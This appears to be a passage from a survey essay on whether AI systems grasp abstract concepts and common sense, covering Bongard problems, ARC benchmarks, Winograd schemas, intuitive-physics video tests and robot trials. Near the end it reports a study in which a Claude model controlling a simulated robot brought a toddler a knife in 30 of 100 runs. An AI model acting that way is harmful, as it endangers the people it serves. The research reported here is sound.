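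In *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), Kim, Ricci and Serre reported that convolutional networks easily learned how shapes were arranged in simple drawings but had much more trouble learning whether two shapes were the same, especially as the images became more varied. They also tested a network designed to compare pairs of objects. When they left one combination of colour and shape out of its training images, what it had learned did not, on average, carry over to that combination, so it had learned the training shapes rather than the relation of sameness.

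Later networks did better. In 2023, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues took vision transformers pretrained on large image collections and trained them further to tell "same" from "different". The best were then almost perfect on kinds of shape not included in this further training. So neural networks can learn the relation, at least when trained on it specifically, but using it as one step in an unfamiliar puzzle is harder.

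### Bongard problems

In a 1970 book, Mikhail Bongard published a set of picture puzzles that require the solver to discover the relevant concept. Each puzzle has six drawings on the left that follow one rule and six on the right that break it or follow another. In problem 19, for example, every shape narrows to a neck, which is horizontal in the drawings on the left and vertical in those on the right. The solver has to notice the necks without being told to look for them, then see that their direction separates the two sides.

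People solve about 47 of 99 Bongard problems on average, and the five best participants in one study averaged about 63. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, gave the same 99 problems to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. It solved 44 alone and 51 with the help of programs.

In the assisted version, the model proposed 12 rules for each problem, after seeing the solutions to some other problems. It then wrote programs to sort the drawings by each rule. Many rules involve a cut-off that is hard to guess, such as how long a shape must be to count as "elongated", so a search procedure tuned the cut-offs. If a program sorted at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, the system used that program's answers. Otherwise, the model judged the drawings itself. Programs did better on spatial problems, and the model's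 own judgement did better on counting problems.

The puzzles are more than fifty years old, so the model's training data may have included the solutions. To check, the researchers gave the model the correct rule and had it sort drawings, then swapped the two sides and repeated the test. Its accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%, so it probably hadn't memorised which drawing belongs on which side. But this is weak evidence that it solved the 44 problems without memorised answers, because a model that had memorised the published rules could reproduce them whichever side came first.

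Problem 75 shows a failure to combine concepts. Its rule is that a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The system never proposed this rule, although the models did about as well as people, or better, on earlier problems about triangles or concavity alone.

Image networks trained without text or labels also capture some of these concepts. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested such networks on computer-drawn Bongard problems. For each problem, they averaged a network's embeddings of six drawings from each side, then assigned a further drawing to the side with the nearer average. The best network was right 64.2% of the time, which is above the 50% expected from guessing but far from solving the puzzles. Untrained networks stayed close to chance.

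### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each task shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet meant the tasks to require only basic knowledge of objects, counting and simple geometry.

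Language models usually receive the grids as numbers, one for each colour. Ye, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning*, give an example from ARC in which the rule is to fill enclosed regions. A small task of that kind, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow, might look like this:

```
Demonstration                Test
input        output          input              correct output
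0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0    0 3 3 3 0       3 3 3 3 0 3 0 3    3 3 3 3 0 3 0 3
0 3 0 3 0    0 3 4 3 0       3 0 0 3 0 3 0 3    3 4 4 3 0 3 0 3
0 3 3 3 0    0 3 3 3 0       3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3    3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The left shape in the test is closed, so its two inner cells turn yellow. The right shape is open at the top, so nothing in it changes. But another rule also fits the demonstration: "turn a black cell yellow if the cells immediately to its left and right are green". On the test grid, this rule would colour the gap between the shapes and the inside of the open shape yellow, but leave the enclosed cells black. Real tasks have several demonstrations, which rule out many such alternatives but not necessarily all.

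### From under 20% to 100%

The test now has three versions. ARC-AGI-1 is the original, and ARC-AGI-2 combines rules in more complex ways. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

The early scores below come from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The score for OpenAI's o3 comes from *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the latest competition results.

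| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | Most approaches | Below 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Preview of o3, high effort | 88% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24.0% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 91.3% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Frontier models | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
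| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, while the o3 and Astra results had no such limits. But those differences are far too small to explain the change within each version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report for the newest version, came out in March, and a general-purpose model had nearly solved the test by September.

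The competition systems give some idea of how this happened. A leading 2024 entry trained its language model further on each task's demonstrations before answering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs for the rule, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 75.6%, the system tries short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed and rejected rules.

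Ye and colleagues trained a vision network with only 18 million weights, tiny by current standards. After brief training on each task's demonstrations, it solved 50.6% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks on the first attempt, but only 6.7% on ARC-AGI-2. A small specialised network therefore seems able to solve about half of ARC-AGI-1, so a middling score on that test is poor evidence of general concepts.

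### What did the adapted setup add?

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores led to a dispute about what the model itself had achieved. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) states one side's view in its title. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

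OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued the opposite in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has the stronger argument about concepts. The preserved reasoning is the model's own and contains no hints about the game, and the people who set the human baseline could remember their earlier thoughts. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapted setup, but between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one. The standard setup evidently also tests how well a model decides what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to do this too, and it now reports both scores.

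Astra also learned the games from little experience. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed them, and on average it used about half as many. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the next steps of a plan. This looks much more like working out rules than matching stored patterns, though ARC Prize stresses that the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals.

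### Are the rules the intended ones?

A correct grid doesn't show which rule a model used to produce it, so Beger and colleagues also asked models to state their rules. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Its 480 test grids were meant to be easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports original scores of 91% for people, 52% for the best ARC competition program of the time and 25% for GPT-4.

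By 2025, o3 had reached 75.6% on the first attempt with grids written as numbers, compared with 73% on the first attempt for people working from images. The researchers then judged by hand whether each stated rule expressed the intended concept, described the demonstrations in an unintended way, or was wrong.

| Model | Correct grids, numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
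|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

For people, the share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule was about 7%.

In one task, the answer is the middle colour in a row, and a person described the rule that way. The colours were represented by numbers, whose numerical order should not have mattered. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 7. If the row is 5, 2, 7, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's rule produced the right answer on the test grid, much as an image classifier can label a cow correctly by detecting grass.

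With images, accuracy scores understate the models' ability to abstract. All three produced the intended rule more often than the correct grid. They had trouble reading details such as the grid's size, so their errors often came from vision rather than abstraction.

The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the figures. About 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, which is very unlikely, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also never saw the numbers, and might have relied on similar patterns if they had. A model may not have used its stated rule to find its answer, although its grid followed that rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

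### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, five further tests for each ARC task:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
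- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

On 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89%, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote, the range was 1% to 8%. The tests also changed the ranking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on output grids but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax M2.5, which scored about 10 percentage points higher on the grids.

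Some of the drop occurs because a model must pass all five tests. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models did better than their scores on the separate tests would predict under this assumption of independence, because a task that was easy in one test tended to be easy in the others.

The researchers emphasise that models' answers often contradicted rules the same models had written correctly. On the public tasks, when a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same task, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program, so this percentage adds little to the fact that such failures occur. Each test also began in a new conversation, without the program the model had written.

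Repeating the tests gives a better measure of robustness. The researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tested it ten more times on each, with fresh examples of the same rule. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks. People would make mistakes too, and the study has no human scores for the five tests. The researchers also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort to save money. These results show that a correct grid overstates what a model can do with a rule, but they don't show how far the models fall short of people.

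### One rule, ten test grids

ConceptARC had only ten hand-made tasks for each of its 16 concepts, all public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 100 new tasks for each concept and checked them by hand. Each task in the resulting set, ConceptARC-100, has three demonstrations and ten test grids.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. In 70% of the tasks, therefore, it solved some grids but failed on others that followed the same rule.

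Occasional slips are unlikely to fully explain Qwen's failures. A solver that knew every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would still get all ten right on about 60% of the tasks, far more than Qwen's 23%. But if Qwen had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the tasks. It therefore seems to grasp some rules firmly and many more only partially.

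Scores varied a lot by concept. Qwen got 83.3% of the grids right for "centre" and 73.4% for "above and below", but 40.3% for "order", 36.3% for "same and different" and 33.3% for "count". The best score of any model for "same and different" was 44.1%. Scores were lower for concepts that require comparing or counting objects than for those that mostly depend on where objects are.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, so these scores don't show what the strongest models can do. They also didn't compare the models with people. Some of the test grids may have been harder than intended, but for 69% of the tasks at least one model solved each of the ten grids, so most of Qwen's failures were on solvable tasks.

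The number of demonstrations mattered more than the size of the model. A network with 18 million weights, trained from scratch on the three demonstrations for each task, solved 17.6% of the grids. With 24 demonstrations it solved 77.4%, more than any of the large models solved with three, and it solved all ten grids on 58.3% of the tasks. The small network could represent the rules well enough but needed more examples to learn them.

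### What do the networks group together?

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs of concepts inside the models. They recorded a model's internal state, which is much like an embedding, just after it read the third demonstration. They then measured how often the states for two tasks with the same label were closer together than the states for two tasks with different labels. Chance is 50%.

In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped tasks mainly by the layout of the grids, while later layers grouped them mainly by operation, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects. The grouping score peaked at 73.4% for operations and 64.5% for the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". Two recolouring tasks, for example, tended to be closer together than two tasks about inside and outside. When the researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked alike, the score for operations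 fell only slightly, to 71.6%, so the grouping by operation doesn't merely reflect visual similarity.

An operation such as "remove" is abstract because it applies to objects of any shape and colour. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the model only matches surface patterns, even though the model's grouping differs from the one the test's designers intended. The result is only a correlation, because nobody altered these internal states to see whether the answers changed.

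Image networks without any language training show something similar. Haim and McNamee subtracted the embedding of an ARC input grid from that of its output grid, leaving a rough record of the change. From one such difference, they could identify its task among 794 with 87.2% accuracy, compared with 43.9% using pixels instead of embeddings. When they randomly recoloured all the grids, the trained networks still reached about 76%. Recognising a change is much easier than carrying it out on a new grid, but the networks had the features needed to recognise it without any training on puzzles.

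### Distant analogies

The concepts in ARC are close to what the grids show, such as lines, gaps and colours. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduces 200 grid puzzles whose rules come from something in the world. In one, teal cells stand for ice, red for hot water and blue for cold water. Ice melts only where hot water touches it, and the number of cells stays the same. A solver who recognises the melting can work out most of the answer.

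Students solved 58.4% of the puzzles in a single attempt. GPT 5.2, the best of four models from about a year ago, solved 48.3% with 12 attempts at each, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7.2%. These scores count any wrong cell as a failure. Allowing small errors widens the gap between students and GPT 5.2 from 10 to 18 points, so such errors don't explain the model's lower score.

A more organised search helped. Chen and colleagues built a system in which one model suggests everyday things a puzzle might represent and another writes and corrects programs based on them. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles that they had chosen mainly because models rarely solved them. The models seem to have known about the relevant things without thinking of them at the right moment. (Whether they know enough about everyday objects and people is a separate question.)

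### Chollet, Mitchell and the case for scale

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience. By this definition, a model trained on millions of similar puzzles shows little intelligence by solving another. His best evidence is the history of the ARC-AGI-1 test. Scores hardly moved between 2019 and 2023, although language models grew enormously. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each task, by training on its demonstrations or by proposing, checking and revising answers. Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" because it departed from the earlier pattern.

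But efficiency is also where AI has progressed fastest. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, but Astra needed fewer. The foundation still doesn't regard Astra as having general intelligence. It defines that as being able to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, which a set of small games can't test.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a co-author of both studies by Beger and colleagues, distinguishes performance from competence. A model may get the right answer without having the concept that the test was meant to measure. The middle-colour puzzle is the clearest example, because the model's rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours. The failures on repeated tests also suggest this. Beger and colleagues accept that the unintended rules fit the demonstrations and don't call them incorrect, but they worry that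 such rules won't carry over to new situations as a person's would, and that people will find them hard to follow.

Others hold that larger models and more training in reasoning are enough, without a new principle. Their best evidence is Astra, a general-purpose model that was close to perfect by September on a test that frontier models had failed completely in March. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that a poor setup can hide an ability a model already has. Frieder's results are harder to reconcile with this view. The system used an existing open model, but Frieder attributes its score to many separate design and training choices, not to any single one.

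Gary Marcus has long argued for a fourth position, that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) sees the model's code-like notes as a vindication of this view. The notes suggest that symbols are useful for this kind of problem. But Astra devised the notation while it played, so the notes are equally good evidence that training can produce symbolic reasoning without a programmer supplying the symbols. It is hard to choose between these readings because, as Marcus complains, OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works.

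Marcus also says that the key question is how robust the ability is. Mitchell's side has the better evidence on this so far, but all of it comes from weaker models, and neither *PotARCin* nor ConceptARC-100 included Astra. If Astra passed the five tests on newly written tasks about as often as people do, and kept passing when the examples changed, the objection would largely no longer hold for puzzles of this kind. If it solved the grids but failed the other tests much more often than people, the objection would apply to the strongest models too.

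## Do learned systems have common sense?

Solving the puzzles in ARC takes almost no knowledge of the world, but handling most everyday situations takes a good deal. A driver who sees a mattress flapping on the roof of the car ahead might drop back, even if they have never seen this before. They know that moving air can lift a light, flat object, especially at high speed, that people often tie mattresses down badly, and that the person in front will probably slow down or pull over on hearing the noise.

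That decision uses knowledge of objects, forces, causes, what usually happens and other people's aims. Common sense is everyday knowledge of these kinds, together with the ability to use it in unfamiliar situations. It would help with cases absent from training because each piece of knowledge applies to many such cases. The facts about wind and loose objects also apply to a Christmas tree, for example, so software that could use them would not need training photos of either object on a roof.

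Researchers first tried to write common-sense knowledge down. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering everyday facts and rules in a formal logical language so that a program could draw conclusions from them. Cyc eventually held millions of statements and found some commercial uses, but it did not produce a program with general common sense. Everyday rules have too many exceptions to list, and many facts are so obvious that nobody thinks to record them. The program also has to work out which of its millions of statements matter in a given situation.

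### The Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing for common sense with pairs of nearly identical sentences. They are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped create the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The test's best-known sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

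The grammar is the same in both versions, so it doesn't reveal the answer. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, he excluded a sentence in which either a racing car or a school bus "was going so fast", because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Choosing correctly therefore seemed to require knowledge of how containers work. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing would score 50%, while people score around 95%.

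Early programs did badly. In a 2016 contest, six systems, most of them using hand-written knowledge, attempted 60 related pronoun problems. The best scored 58%. Those with hand-written knowledge did no better than chance, because their makers had put in only the facts that the published examples required.

Language models trained on large amounts of text then solved the problem within a year. Such a model can replace "it" with each candidate and compare the probabilities of the two resulting sentences. In May 2019, Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. Another group's system reached 90.1% in November.

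Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test had failed to measure common sense. Some of the sentences could be solved through obvious word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences. But a program that solved those 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so obvious associations explain little of the 90%.

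Elazar and colleagues later attributed the models' high scores to loose scoring, subtler patterns in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training text. When they corrected for these, the models' accuracy fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues add that a model further trained on pronoun problems may be unable to use the same knowledge for anything else. The test also didn't require explanations, and models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right reason for it.

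The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted much of this in a 2011 email, which warned that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. However, the models that passed this flawed test may or may not have common sense. Kocijan and colleagues also cite nonsensical answers from language models, but their examples date from 2022 or earlier and are poor evidence about models from late 2026.

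### Removing the giveaways

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to repair the test with many more questions and an automatic filter called AfLite. They worked as follows:

1. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 77,000 questions in pairs, each pair including a word from a random how-to article so that the topics would vary. Other workers checked them, and 53,000 passed.
2. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those. They used it to compute an embedding of each remaining question.
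3. AfLite trained 64 simple classifiers on the embeddings, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions. Each classifier then answered the questions outside its sample.
4. AfLite deleted the questions that the classifiers most often got right, up to 500 at a time, as long as at least 75% of the answers to each were correct.
5. It repeated the last two steps until a round found fewer than 500 questions to delete.

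After the deletions, 12,282 questions remained. In one of the deleted questions, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The classifiers could answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. In one of the remaining questions, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

People scored 94.0%. The best model scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including many of the deleted ones, and 59.4% after training on about 800. People need no such training, so the models' dependence on it suggests that they were learning about the questions as well as the world.

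The filter may also have removed fair questions, since knowing that animals like what excites them is a small piece of common sense. Because AfLite used RoBERTa's embeddings, it kept the questions that were hard for RoBERTa in particular, much as ImageNet-A kept the photos that one ResNet-50 got wrong. Kocijan and colleagues object that many WinoGrande questions break Levesque's rules. They also report that language models later reached nearly human scores on all benchmarks of this type, so the filter only delayed the problem.

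### Strange and impossible pictures

Pictures can also test common sense. WHOOPS!, a 2023 collection of 500 computer-generated images, includes one of Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. To explain what is odd about it, a model has to recognise both and know that Einstein died long before smartphones existed. Winoground adapts Winograd schemas to images, using pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding plants". A model must match each caption to the right picture.

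A model can have common sense and still give a wrong answer about an impossible picture. Models that report four legs on a five-legged animal, as in the altered-object tests, have learned how many legs such animals usually have, but they rely on that knowledge instead of the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to isolate this error. The benchmark shows models an original picture, an edited one or both together, and counts a wrong answer as "biased" if it matches the usual expectation.

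A test question can also give away too much. Asking a model what is wrong with a picture reveals that something is wrong, a hint the model would not get outside a test. *FADE* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested whether models can find and explain an anomaly in a video without such a hint.

### Does a model notice when an object vanishes?

Babies can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists show them possible and impossible events and measure how long they look at each. A baby who looks longer at a toy that seems to pass through a wall probably expected the wall to stop it. Researchers have adapted this method, called violation of expectation, for models that predict video.

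V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from videos with parts hidden. One network, the encoder, turns video into embeddings, and another, the predictor, uses the embeddings of the visible parts to predict those of the hidden parts. For a clip x, its "surprise" is the prediction error

$$S = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\, f_T(x)\big)$$

where f_C(x) is the embedding of the part the predictor receives, f_T(x) that of the part it must predict, p the predictor and d a measure of distance. If V-JEPA has learned that objects don't vanish, its error should be higher when one does.

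V-JEPA scored almost perfectly on IntPhys, an early test of this kind with simple scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay out of view for longer. Its violations include objects that vanish, change, jump from place to place or pass through one another.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either carries straight on or changes direction. The ball can carry on only if the path is clear and change direction only if it is blocked, so a model can't do well by always preferring one ending.

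| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B (video prediction) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in words) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The models' figures are the best of several runs, so if anything they overstate the models' ability. They date from 2025, and newer language models may do much better. More recent work on video models has found only slightly better results. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of video generators and video encoders to separate possible from impossible events, and all of them scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2.

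### What the surprise score measures

A high prediction error may have nothing to do with physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on computer-generated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In both cases, the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
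|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

The average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This meant the error was higher for the impossible event over the gap, as it should be, but higher for the possible event on the platform. The researchers set a single threshold above which an event counted as impossible. Balanced accuracy was 80.7% over the gap and 27.1% on the platform, and the threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events.

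A video's total error can hide such mistakes. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the error over the whole video with the error at the exact place and time of the violation. It tested a small V-JEPA model partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children. By the usual whole-video score, the model was right on 66 of 150 pairs, but on 19 of those 66, the error at the violation gave the wrong answer.

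Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball or one without it. For one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. When they hid much more of the picture, as in the model's original training, the same version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds.

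The encoder's embeddings still contained the information that the predictor failed to use. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor for 3,000 more steps, on artificial scenes of a ball entering a box. The share of scenes in which it predicted the ball was still in the box rose from 5% to 100%. The model's IntPhys score also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar training without boxes raised the score too. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model expects hidden objects to persist.

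Xie and Alanwar used simple artificial scenes and a model from 2025, and they did not test its successor, V-JEPA 2.1. Their experiments are better evidence about how to interpret the tests than about the best video models of late 2026.

### Comparing two objects

In *Principia* (2026), Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues avoided prediction error altogether by comparing two objects in one scene. If two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps, they should arrive together, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. For arrival times t₁ and t₂, a generated video scores

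$$1 - \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{t_1 + t_2}$$

Video can look realistic without showing realistic physics. Across eight kinds of motion, none of six video generators averaged more than 0.42 on a test of physics, although all scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. When the physics test compares the times taken by two blocks, times of 1 and 1.5 seconds score 0.8, and a score of 0.42 would mean that one block took nearly four times as long as the other.

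The researchers also tested whether four vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, could spot videos that broke such rules. The best was right 67% of the time. But many people wrongly believe that heavy things fall faster, so part of this test is closer to school physics than to common sense.

When a test is posed in words, the wording can give away the answer. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *PhysVista* that models could answer questions in PhysBench, an earlier benchmark, without watching the video. Their own benchmark uses fixed question templates to prevent this, and they still found substantial weaknesses in models' physical reasoning.

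### Common sense in action

A system that controls a robot has to act on its knowledge, so knowledge without understanding is easier to detect. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

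OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal each time. In 90 combined attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

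These failures could come from poor control of the hands. A model may know that laundry goes in the drum but be unable to pick up a sock. Anthropic found in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised software already trained to control movement. Success on the humanoid test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than failure is of what it doesn't know.

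In another robot test, RoboColiseum, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Its control was therefore good enough, and its mistake was in choosing where to hold the pot.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared what five recent Claude models said and did in the same six everyday scenarios. The models first responded to written descriptions, then controlled a simulated robot. They nearly always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure does not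 estimate how often this would happen in a home.

### What, if anything, is missing?

Ernest Davis of New York University and Gary Marcus argue that language models lack a world model, a representation of the things in a situation and how they can change. A person uses the same facts about containers to understand a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase, to follow what someone is doing when they pack, and to put milk in a fridge. In their history of the Winograd Schema Challenge, Davis, Marcus and their co-authors suspect that a language model may be able to use such facts in one task but not in another.

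The knife experiment fits that suspicion, although a model that fails to recognize a knife may not lack any knowledge about knives. The broader claim that these systems cannot build world models is no longer true, at least for small, regular worlds. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra represented the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and used those rules to plan. A kitchen has far more objects than those games, and its rules are far less regular.

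Melanie Mitchell has warned that a right answer doesn't prove understanding, and the history of common-sense tests suggests that it doesn't prove common sense either. Language models passed the Winograd test without settling whether they have common sense, and V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys rose whether or not its extra training included boxes. But Astra's successes are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the room and the details of the task changed with every attempt.

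Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that machines can't get enough common sense from text and should learn as babies do, largely by watching. V-JEPA came out of this research programme. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) concludes from V-JEPA's results that a system can acquire intuitive physics by predicting video, without built-in knowledge of objects. Later tests suggest that this conclusion was premature for the models as released. They don't refute the approach, because V-JEPA 2 learned to predict that a ball would stay in a box after a little extra training.

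Others think watching is not enough and a system needs a body. Babies also push, drop and chew things, and so learn what their actions cause. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that video alone may not be enough. Xu and Cai mention that a V-JEPA model trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children did poorly on IntPhys 2. But 472 hours is about six weeks of one child's waking life, so this is weak evidence against learning by watching.

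Robot results now count against the strong version of the claim. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models took the top two places in a robot-control index in November 2026, ahead of every system designed for robots. Across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months. Much of what a robot needs to know can evidently come from sources other than experience with a body. Such experience may still matter for the remaining tasks, many of which involve touch and grip.

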